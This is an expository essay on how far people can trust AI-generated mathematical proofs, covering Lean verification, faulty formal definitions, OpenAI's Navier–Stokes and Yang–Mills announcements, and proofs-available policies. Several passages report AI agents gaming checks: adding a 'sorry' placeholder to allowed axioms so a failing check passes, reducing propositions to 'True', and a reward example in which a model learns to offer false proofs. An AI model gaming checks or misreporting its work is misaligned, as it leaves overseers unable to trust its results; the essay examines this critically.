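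If they learned instead that con-leche, nanoda and the official kernel shared a serious bug, both would have to reconsider. Bernard can check any single inference in the file, but he has not worked through the whole derivation as he did with 83 × 97. He relies on an argument that a correct checker accepts only valid proofs, and on his own observation that the checker accepted this one. His position resembles the one he was in after questioning the system about two graphs, except that Anna does not have to take his word for the result, because she can run the same program on the same file.

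Until Anna checks for herself, she too depends on testimony. If the joint statement turned out to be a forgery, Bernard would be unaffected, but she would have to find someone else who had run the checks. However, the people she relies on are answerable for their testimony, and many others have already checked the matter, as she could too.

People therefore accepted the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 partly on derivation and partly on testimony. Computers had followed the derivation, and people trusted those computers and, in most cases, the reports of others who had run them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. That judgement is reasonable because people can examine in detail how the proof was checked, even though they cannot read the proof itself.

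## Whether the statement proved is the statement claimed

The programs that checked the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 checked a proof of one sentence in Lean's language. Con-leche, nanoda and the official kernel would still have accepted the proof if that sentence had differed slightly from what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, because their rules don't refer to what Riemann conjectured.

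A large AI result now often comes with a formal statement and its Lean proof, a paper for people to read, and a public announcement. These can fail to match in three ways:

- The formal statement may differ from the theorem that mathematicians have in mind.
- The Lean proof may differ from the proof in the paper.
- The announcement may give the public a wrong idea of the theorem.

Any of these can happen without the others, and a kernel detects none of them.

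### A true theorem about nothing

Suppose a system has to prove facts about pulses, meaning signals that rise and fall smoothly and are zero outside some stretch of time. It defines a pulse as a polynomial *f* such that *f*(*x*) = 0 whenever *x* is less than 0 or greater than 1. This looks sensible, since polynomials are smooth. The system then states that the area under every pulse is 0, and proves it:

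1. Let *f* be a pulse. Then *f*(2), *f*(3), *f*(4) and so on are all 0.
2. A polynomial of degree *n* has at most *n* zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Since *f* has infinitely many zeros, it is zero everywhere.
3. The area under the zero function is 0.

Every step is valid, so a kernel would accept the proof. The theorem is true of pulses as the system defined them, but only the zero function meets that definition. A real pulse with a single hump has a positive area, so an engineer who read only the theorem would draw a false conclusion from it.

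The mistake becomes harder to see when other definitions build on it. Suppose the system defines a function *u* as a solution to an equation if the product of *f* and a certain expression in *u* has a total area of 0 for every pulse *f*. When the only *f* to test is the zero function, every *u* passes, so the system can prove that any function is a solution.

*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar case. The Vlasov equation gives the average behaviour of a very large number of interacting particles, and Miller directed an AI agent that wrote the Lean proofs. One definition tested possible solutions against functions that had to be infinitely differentiable and zero outside a bounded region. But the symbol it used for "infinitely differentiable" had changed its meaning in Mathlib to "analytic", a stronger property. An analytic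 function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere, so the only function left to test against was the zero function.

Lean still compiled the project without errors. A human reader noticed the problem and confirmed it with a thirty-second query, and the correction changed twelve places in the code.

Lean's default values can also hide an empty definition. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, point out that Lean defines division by zero as 0. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a less familiar example. Let *n* be the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, since *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a file can define *n* this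 way and prove theorems about it.

Sometimes the error is in the ordinary statement. Mejari and colleagues formalized a textbook lemma about recovering random noise from a filtered signal and found that, under the book's assumptions, it holds with probability 1 but not for every possible sequence of noise, a qualification the book omits.

### What a list of axioms can reveal

A Lean user can finish any proof by typing "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean treat the remaining goal as proved. Lean normally prints a warning, and the command that lists what a theorem depends on shows an extra axiom.

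Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that the warning is not enough. They ran a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on 659 formal problems from the Putnam competition, with up to 128 attempts at each. It appeared to solve 44, with proofs that compiled and passed the standard scan for "sorry". But when Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms each proof used, 19 of the 44 depended on the placeholder. One of Lean's search commands could apparently leave it in a proof without triggering the usual warning. The two other models they tested produced no such proofs, so the 43 per cent failure rate applies only to this model on these problems.

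Those 19 files had the right statements but no complete proofs. A list of axioms is good at revealing incomplete proofs, but it cannot reveal an assumption that someone has written into the theorem itself. For example, "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then the Riemann hypothesis is true" has a one-line proof that needs no unusual axioms.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a quantum complexity theory project that ran into this limit. Its developers turned an unproved premise into an explicit condition of the theorem, where only other checks and mathematical review could catch it. Later, an AI agent added the placeholder to the project's list of expected axioms to make a failing check pass. An audit detected the change fourteen minutes later, and the project recorded no other case of this kind.

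A statement can also lose its content. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports on AI agents that translated a verified compiler from Rocq into Lean. The first full audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 propositions to "True", which anyone can prove in one step. It also found that an apparently successful build of the whole project had compiled only one top-level file. The developers restored the propositions before relying on any further checks.

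*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites two studies that found similar problems. In one, Lean accepted 34 of a group of agents' 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. The other, an audit of Lean test problems, found hundreds of defects, including theorems whose conditions nothing could satisfy. These findings show that compiling is weak evidence that a statement means what its author intended. They come from difficult or badly supervised settings, so they do not give the error rate for a carefully reviewed theorem.

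### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper and Lean code about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The theorem is that a fluid initially at rest and acted on by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI described the code as a formalization of the paper's results.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen reported two places where the code and the paper differ. One is an estimate that bounds the size of the solution to an auxiliary equation. The paper's bound uses the first four derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, because it requires more information to reach the same kind of conclusion. The difference may not matter for the main result, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order.

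The other difference is in the bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's argument depends on a published theorem about an operator that helps recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operator, but its bound contains an extra quantity. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

They ran a small experiment that suggests how such differences arise. They gave ChatGPT the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a "proof" that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean had confirmed the claim, but the written proof was still wrong. If the only test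 is whether the code compiles, a system that replaces a bad argument with a good one passes without anyone learning that the original was bad.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks it solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

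That is quite possible, and two correct proofs would be better than one. But readers then cannot treat the Lean check as a referee's report on the paper. This does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere has to check the paper's argument for it, because the corresponding Lean theorem does not establish it. We also cannot tell from two mismatches how closely the rest of the paper follows the code.

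The same study makes a broader claim, that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). This is because a text may define an object whose existence no general procedure can settle, like a harder version of the smallest *n* above. The limit applies to handling all possible texts, and human translators have no known way around it either. It gives little reason to doubt any particular translation, so the practical case rests on the examples.

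### What the public heard

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the result as a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The official problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the fluid's motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, both of which allow an outside force.

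The company's description therefore fits the official wording, and its announcement mentions the force. But Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without one. Someone who read only a headline might think OpenAI had proved that a fluid can break down without an applied force. A perfect match between the Lean code and version C would not correct that impression. A similar dispute arose over what OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem shows.

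### Ways to check a statement

The simplest precaution is to put the theorem, and any definitions it needs beyond the standard library, in a short file that people can read. In an archived Lean community discussion, one user argued that such files should import nothing outside Mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target.

Software can then check that a solver has proved the target statement. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool of the same name that compares two files. Mathematicians also use the tool to guard against malicious proofs. The person who sets the problem writes a challenge file, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the solver supplies a solution file. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the same statement, that every definition used in the statement is the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The benchmark in Reservoir's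 *lean eval* also keeps each statement in a file that solvers are not supposed to edit.

This would stop a solver from quietly redefining "pulse", but would not help if the challenge file already contained the bad definition, because a solver who matched a faulty challenge exactly would pass. In January 2026 a contributor to another discussion, archived by the Lean community (2026), said he thought a public formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong, and asked whether experts had checked it, though this was only one person's opinion.

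Comparator is also easier to fool when the solver has to supply a definition. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the person who set it expects the answer "True" or "False". A solver can instead answer "the Riemann hypothesis", since every statement is equivalent to itself. Reservoir therefore says that such answers always need another check, possibly by a human.

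Two people can also formalize the claim separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This is likely to catch a slip that only one of them made, but not a misunderstanding they share or an error in a library that both use. Restating the theorem in simpler terms can help too. For example, Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about sums of divisors. A reader could check a Lean version of the inequality without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function, but would then rely on Lagarias's proof of the equivalence.

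People can also test definitions on familiar cases. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) imagines a library whose "IsPrime" covers only primes greater than 3. The library could correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, although 2 and 3 do not. Trying to prove that 2 satisfies "IsPrime" would expose the problem, just as asking for a single nonzero pulse would have exposed the other problem. *CompCert4Lean* used tests of this general kind alongside a reading of the source. Passing them is inductive evidence, since a definition can be right in every tested case and wrong in another.

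That leaves expert review, which takes a lot of work because a short statement can depend on many definitions. If a theorem depends on 200 definitions and reviewers leave an error in one of every 1,000, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one is wrong, assuming the errors are independent. Reviews also go out of date. The Vlasov definition failed because the meaning of a symbol had changed, and Guu warns that any update to a library may cause the same problem in projects that use it.

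AI systems can do some of this reviewing, but their record is mixed. In the spring of 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks on meaning. According to Bastounis and colleagues, one Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported translating 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest rechecking a random sample of comparisons made by people and by agents to measure how often each is wrong.

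### Whether testimony returns

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that anyone can machine-check a Lean proof, which "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". This is right about whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But the check doesn't establish that the formal statement means the same as version C. A program can compare two formal statements, but it can't compare a formal statement with the idea in a mathematician's head, so a person has to read the statement and judge whether it expresses that idea.

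A person who makes this judgement herself does not rely on testimony. The number of people who can do this varies greatly between theorems. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem is 13 million lines long, but Guu notes that the theorem's statement involves only positive whole numbers, addition, equality and powers. Anyone who knows school algebra and learns a little Lean notation can read the statement.

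Guu's own theorem is much harder to check. It connects the Monster, the largest of the exceptional finite groups called sporadic groups, with a function from the theory of elliptic curves. The Lean statement is three lines long, but the meaning of its terms depends on two large libraries, which represented one of the central objects differently. Guu concludes that the work of reviewing such definitions "can only be trusted", and that mathematicians must again rely on maintainers and experts.

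This correctly describes the position of most readers, who accept the theorem partly because someone told them that the formal statement is the right one. It goes too far as a claim about what is possible, because another expert can always repeat the review, and the definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

So readers of a formal theorem still rely on testimony, but they have to believe human experts about what a fairly short text means, whereas Anna had to believe a learned system about whether 8051 was prime. Other experts can contradict this testimony, and it is stronger when the experts giving it have no interest in the proof's success, as with Loeffler and Stoll's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which predates the proof. If a company's system writes both the statement and the proof, readers have a greater need for an outsider to have examined the statement.

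They also need that outsider more when no person has read the proof. Anyone who followed the proof about pulses would see at the second step that every pulse is zero, and would suspect the definition. Mathematicians routinely discover bad definitions while trying to follow or use a theorem. A kernel accepts the same step, so the people who review the statement have to look for the mistake on purpose.

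## Asserting results while keeping the proofs available

Most people who rely on a result never look at its proof, even when they could. A company can therefore save everyone time with a proofs-available policy, under which it states its system's results without showing the proofs each time, but keeps them open to inspection or promises to provide them on request.

Suppose the system that told Anna that 8051 is not prime now puts a button marked "proof" beside every answer. Anna reads the answer and believes it without pressing the button. She has no more of a derivation than before. If the button gives her a better reason to believe the answer, that is because of what would happen if she or somebody else pressed it.

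### What a speaker takes on by asserting

The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion fits this policy well. On his view, someone who asserts a claim entitles others to rely on it and repeat it, and takes on a duty to justify it if they challenge it, but normally not before. Some default of this kind seems necessary, because a justification consists of further assertions. If each of those also needed a justification before anyone could rely on it, nobody could rely on any assertion.

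Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares this account with an older one associated with C. S. Peirce, on which a speaker accepts liability if the claim turns out to be false. Shapiro finds Brandom's kind of account more defensible. The proofs-available policy needs both the duty to justify, which requires the speaker to produce the proof when asked, and liability, which gives the speaker a reason not to make the claim without a proof. The linguist David Schlangen (2025) made the point about liability in a lecture, arguing that something is not a commitment if breaking it cannot have consequences.

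It is harder to say who holds the commitment when a machine produces the sentence. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may let it meet the first, but it still fails the second. Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use such a system to make assertions on their own behalf, as a company might use a spokesman.

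In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr objects to assigning the commitment to the owner, because a speaker owes the truth to the person addressed, and that person holds the speaker to it. In one example, an assistant says that a film starts at 8 pm, the user complains that it did not, and the assistant apologises. The user is dealing with the assistant, not its manufacturer. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that chatbots really speak or widen our notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers to widen it. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position, classing chatbots as "proto-assertors".

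Löhr describes the conversation correctly, but the assistant loses nothing by apologizing, and the apology would not satisfy a person who had lost a year's work to a false theorem. The two parts of the commitment, justifying the result and suffering the consequences if it is false, can belong to different parties. A chatbot can often justify a result, since it will print an argument whenever someone asks for one. The company can suffer the consequences, though it may employ nobody who understands the argument. The policy needs both, and a company that prints "this system can make mistakes" under every answer has accepted very little responsibility for the consequences.

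*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that asserting something includes being ready to engage with later questions about it. But when a user comes back in six months with a question, the company may have replaced the model, and the new one may have no record of the answer. A stored proof avoids this problem because the user can check it without the original model.

### Why leave any proof unread?

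If an expert needed a month to check each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, checking them all would take about 60 years of work. A system that finds proofs quickly would lose much of its benefit if nobody could use a result until somebody had checked it by hand.

How much a result matters also depends on how much work will be built on it. Suppose a result has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and a careful check takes five hours. A researcher who plans to spend 1,000 hours building on it would lose 20 hours on average if she didn't check, so she should check it first. Her colleague, who plans to spend only 100 hours, would lose two on average, so he should skip the check. Keeping the proof available lets each of them decide separately, and lets the colleague check later if his project grows.

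This argument is weaker for formal proofs and certificates, which a computer can often check in minutes.

### Four ways to keep a proof available

The strongest way to keep a proof available is to publish it with the claim. Anyone can then examine it immediately, without asking permission or revealing their doubts. Copies will also survive if the company closes or regrets the claim.

A company may have a reason not to publish a proof. For example, a proof that a widely used cipher is weak could help thieves. The company can instead deposit the proof with a third party, such as a journal or a public agency, which agrees to release it on certain conditions. Doubters then have to trust the third party to hold the right file and keep the agreement. If the third party's own experts have read the proof, they can also testify to it.

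Promising the proof on request is weaker than publishing it, because the company decides who gets it and when, and outsiders cannot tell a slow reply from a missing proof. When a user asks a learned system for a proof, it may write one for the first time instead of retrieving the basis of its earlier claim. If it had no proof before, it may now produce a convincing but flawed one. A company can also announce a theorem before releasing the proof, as OpenAI did with its Yang–Mills theorem.

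In the fourth version, a company commits to a proof now and reveals it later. It can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find two files with the same string. The company can publish the string with its claim, then publish the file containing the proof a month later. Anyone can then compute the string again and confirm that the company has not altered the file. Encryption can serve a similar purpose. The organisers of First Proof uploaded encrypted answers that would become readable on a set date, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*.

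A hash shows that the file existed when the company published the string, but not that the file contains a valid proof, since any file would give a similar-looking string. A company could also publish one string for a file that claims to prove a conjecture and another for a file that claims to refute it, and later reveal whichever file suited it. Readers therefore need to know how many strings the company has published.

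### When a false claim does not pay

Suppose a company gains *g* from a false claim that nobody exposes, and loses *L* if somebody does. Let *q* be the probability of exposure. On average the false claim is worth

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*.

If staying silent is worth nothing, the claim does not pay when this is less than zero, which means that

*q* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, the claim has a negative expected return once *q* exceeds 10 per cent. The policy can therefore deter lies even if most would escape notice. A company with more to lose needs less watching, since if *L* is 99, the expected gain and loss balance at a 1 per cent chance of exposure. For a new firm that would lose only as much as it stood to gain, they balance at 50 per cent.

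The formula assumes that exposure cancels the gain. A company that sells shares on the day of the announcement may keep the money even after exposure, in which case the condition becomes *q* > *g*/*L*. If *g* is larger than *L*, the company will not be deterred even if exposure is certain.

The probability *q* also depends on somebody checking the proof, noticing the error and getting others to listen. If the chances of these are 30, 70 and 50 per cent, *q* is 10.5 per cent, which is barely enough in the first example.

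Many false results are honest mistakes, and fear of exposure does not stop people from asserting what they believe. It may make them check first, but this takes a higher chance of exposure, *q*, than discouraging lies does. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's results are false and an internal check would find every error. For each false result it stops, the check saves the company *qL* − (1 − *q*)*g*. With a gain *g* of 1, a loss *L* of 9 and a *q* of 50 per cent, the saving is 4, or an average of 0.2 for each result checked. If a check costs more than that, the company is better off publishing without one. At a *q* of 10 per cent, which is just enough to discourage lying, the saving is zero and the company has no reason to check.

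### Who bears the penalty

A fine or a humiliating retraction does not change a trained network's weights, so it will not make the network's next answer more careful. The network has no money to lose and, as far as anyone knows, does not feel humiliation. A penalty can affect its behaviour only if the people who run it respond, for example by retraining it.

Training can include something like a penalty, but the same inequality applies. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for each false proof that graders accept, −9 for each one they catch, and 0 for admitting that it has no proof. Training strengthens whichever behavior earns more reward on average. If the graders catch fewer than one false proof in ten, the model will learn to offer false proofs, even though the penalty is nine times the reward.

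Outside training, the penalties fall on people and companies, often the wrong ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, note that lawyers' misuse of AI tools has led to policies that make users responsible for the accuracy of generated answers. The user is then penalized for an error that the company was better placed to prevent. If the company bears only a small part of the harm its false claims cause, *L* is small in its calculation even when the total harm is enormous.

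### Waiting for somebody else to check

Everyone who relies on a result benefits when somebody checks it, but only the checker does the work, so each reader has a reason to leave the checking to others.

Suppose 1,000 people read a claim and each checks the proof with probability 0.001. The probability that nobody checks is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the probability that at least one person checks is about 63 per cent. People who rely on the result without looking at the proof do not change this figure. Adding readers does not raise it either if each reader becomes proportionally less likely to check. With a million readers who each check with probability one in a million, it is still about 63 per cent.

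A larger audience can make a proof less likely to be checked. Suppose checking takes each reader 1 unit of effort, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units if nobody checked. A reader will leave the job to others if the chance that at least one of them does it is above 90 per cent, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. With two readers, neither gains by changing course when each checks 90 per cent of the time, and the proof goes unchecked 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 readers, each checks about 0.23 per cent of the time, and the proof goes unchecked about 10 per cent of the time.

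In the first example, *q* had to exceed only 10 per cent to deter a liar, so a 63 per cent chance of a check could still be enough. But releasing many results at once lowers the chance that any one of them is checked. If a thousand readers make one check in total on average, and choose at random among 722 papers, each paper has only about a 0.14 per cent chance of being checked.

The lack of objections is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose Anna thinks a theorem is 80 per cent likely to be true, and a year passes without anyone finding a mistake. If a false theorem had a 50 per cent chance of being exposed in that time, her confidence should rise to about 89 per cent. If the chance was only 5 per cent, it should rise to about 81 per cent. She has to know whether anyone checked the proof to judge how much the lack of objections should raise her confidence.

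One remedy is to pay an independent reviewer to check some of the results. If the reviewer picks 15 per cent of a company's results at random after the company has announced them, and notices 70 per cent of the false ones among them, *q* is 10.5 per cent even if no volunteer checks anything. With such a reviewer, and a company that has enough to lose, the button beside Anna's answer gives her some reason to believe the answer, even though she never presses it.

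### Whether people ask, and whether they look

Scientists have long followed a similar policy, and many papers state that their data are available on request. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 3,556 articles that 333 journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of these, the authors said they would share their data. When Gabelica and colleagues asked for it, 93 per cent of those authors declined or did not reply, and 6.8 per cent supplied it.

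Promising to share data on request may not make sharing more likely. Hussey (2025), in *Data is not available upon request*, asked for the data behind 52 psychology articles. Authors supplied it for 3 of the 18 articles that promised data on request and for 8 of the 31 that had no statement about data. The sample is too small to show that a promise makes sharing less likely, but it gives no sign that a promise helps. Some addresses no longer worked, and some authors had left academia. Others said they could share the data only through a university platform that did not yet exist. Hussey also cites a review of 13 studies in which the rate of sharing ranged from 0 to 37 per cent.

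A company that keeps a proof on file has fewer reasons to refuse a request for it than a researcher asked for data. Proofs contain no patient records, and a company can respond even when an individual employee is on leave. Companies could well share proofs more often than researchers share data. But both promises are equally easy to make if nobody checks whether they are kept, and researchers quoted in Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* describe monitoring at most journals as "almost non-existent".

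People rarely look at the evidence for a result, even when it is only a click away. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They made 68,879 unique Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a link in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Pew recorded only the first three links in each summary. Many of the searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

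People seem to click on references more often when their task is to judge accuracy, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with the system whose references attracted the most attention, the students clicked on only about 12 per cent of them. Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate, but they had more reason to check references than most users do.

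The mere presence of references makes people more trusting. In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust in the answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Checking the links can remove this effect. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than people who saw none, although this comparison included only 193 checked questions.

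So if few people follow the links, a company can gain trust by supplying links that lead nowhere. The remedy is again for a few people to check the links and tell the others what they find.

### Whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors

A reader who cannot tell a good proof from a bad one gains nothing by opening it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They split the participants into five groups of 25 and paid a small bonus for each correct judgement.

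| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but the full reasoning raised acceptance only of right answers. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

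Most of these participants could not solve the problems they were working on. People do much better when they can follow each step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in solutions to easier problems and showed them to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the planted error 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7 per cent of correct solutions. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they located the error 57.1 per cent of the time and wrongly reported errors in 19.2 per cent of correct solutions. A company that chose its format by customer preference could therefore make its errors harder to find.

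A missing step is harder to notice than a false one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people failed to notice omitted steps in nearly 60 per cent of cases. This is especially worrying for long proofs, where the referees of First Proof found that systems passed quickly over the hardest parts.

Irons and colleagues compared giving people an explanation with giving them the evidence. They showed 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science, and made 30 per cent of them wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation by a language model instructed to justify the answer.

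People who saw the explanation were quickest, taking about 25 seconds for each correct judgement, compared with 33 for the passages and 46 for the article. But they accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers, when only about 70 per cent were right. Combined with the accuracy scores, this implies that they accepted roughly 60 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with about 26 per cent for the article and 19 per cent for the passages. Those who saw passages also rejected more of the right answers. The passages and the article gave readers evidence to compare with the answer, whereas the explanation was further testimony from a machine.

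People can learn which sources to distrust if somebody tells them how earlier claims turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of five questions with a language model. The researchers told some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. Without feedback, the wrong models persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the right models 38 per cent. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong models persuaded them 21 per cent of the time and the right models 67 per cent. A company that follows the proofs-available policy could provide similar feedback by listing, beside each new claim, which of its past claims outsiders have checked and what they found.

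### What an available proof cannot do

A person who cannot follow a proof benefits from access to it only if others check it and she hears what they found. She therefore still depends on testimony, now from the checkers as well as the source. The policy helps her by making more people able to contradict the company.

Forecasts and diagnoses have no derivation to make available, and an explanation may only persuade, as it did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. A company would do better to let others inspect its records of past predictions.

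The policy also does not prevent a system from misleading people by choosing which true results to report. Suppose a bank asks a system whether a new cipher is safe. The system reports that three kinds of attack fail and supplies a proof for each. It has also found a fourth kind that works, but does not mention it. Bernard checks all three proofs and finds them correct. If he takes them as a fair sample of what the system found, he will advise the bank to use a broken cipher.

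A speaker can give a valid proof and still not say enough. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, summarises the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative speakers, who should be informative, speak from knowledge, stay relevant and be clear. Almotahari argues that present language models cannot be cooperative speakers, because cooperation requires a kind of respect for the other person's goals that they lack. The bank's problem does not depend on this claim, since a human salesman capable of such respect could leave out the same attack.

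Someone who misleads in this way also faces less risk of exposure. Every statement the system made was true, so a reader who checks the proofs will find nothing false, and *q* stays close to zero until somebody else discovers the fourth attack.

Bernard could ask for a proof that no attack will work, which would rule out selection, but for most ciphers nobody has one. He could ask the system to list everything it tried, but he would have to trust that the list was complete. It would be safer for the bank to run the system on its own computers and keep the logs.

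## OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, announced before it was released

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics. The company gave the unpublished 1,147-page proof to five physicists and let them decide when to release it. It published two other major results the same day, so the three can be compared.

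### What it means for the theory to exist

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. In its pure form, it describes only the fields that carry a force, without quarks or other matter. Predictions based on the theory match experiments very closely, but mathematicians had never shown that its equations define a consistent quantum theory.

Space and time are continuous and have no edge, so a field has infinitely many values to keep track of. Physicists often get round this by replacing space and time with a grid of points in a finite box. The field then has only finitely many values, and mathematicians can define every prediction exactly as an average over them. Roughly, the theory exists if the predictions approach definite values as the grid spacing shrinks to zero and the box grows without limit, and if those values obey the general rules for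 a quantum field theory.

This could fail if, for example, the predictions grew without bound, or if the limit described a different and much less interesting theory in which particles never affect one another. When Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, no known theory of interacting particles in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) obeyed the rules.

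The second half of the prize problem is the mass gap, the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI did not claim to have proved it.

### What a reader could believe at each date

According to OpenAI, the model produced the written proof on 9 September, the day after the company released its Navier–Stokes paper. Because the proof was so long and complex, the company waited for a Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. Until then, its employees could judge the proof only by the text and the model's record. After that, they also had a formal proof that Lean had accepted, but the public had not yet heard the claim.

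On 26 October OpenAI announced the proof without releasing it. Readers already had good reason to believe that the theory exists, since physicists had assumed it for decades, but the claim that someone had proved it was new. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had "no obvious showstoppers" but was very complicated. The company's word was a fairly good reason to believe that someone had completed a proof, because five experts had the file and could have exposed a fabrication within weeks.

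But readers did not know which statement Lean had accepted. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who writes a blog about mathematics and physics, at first suspected that the theorem might cover only a finite box. In early November he noted in *OpenAI Conference at KITP* that there was still no information about what the model had proved or how. Suppose a reader was 97 per cent sure that Lean had accepted a valid proof of some statement, but only 60 per cent sure that the statement was what mathematicians mean by the existence of Yang–Mills theory. That reader should have been about 58 per cent sure that OpenAI had proved existence. Complete trust in the Lean check would have raised this only to 60 per cent.

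Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists David Gross, a Nobel laureate, as head of the committee, with Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Jaffe, who helped to found the Clay Institute. Their involvement was not an endorsement, because as of 26 October none of them had vouched for the proof. According to Hindustan Times, they said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

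On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published an assessment and about a million lines of Lean. Mint reports that the committee's members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and that they said of the written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They therefore relied on Lean for the validity of the proof and on their own reading for the meaning of the statement. Others could now repeat both checks, given a suitable computer for the first and the right training for the second.

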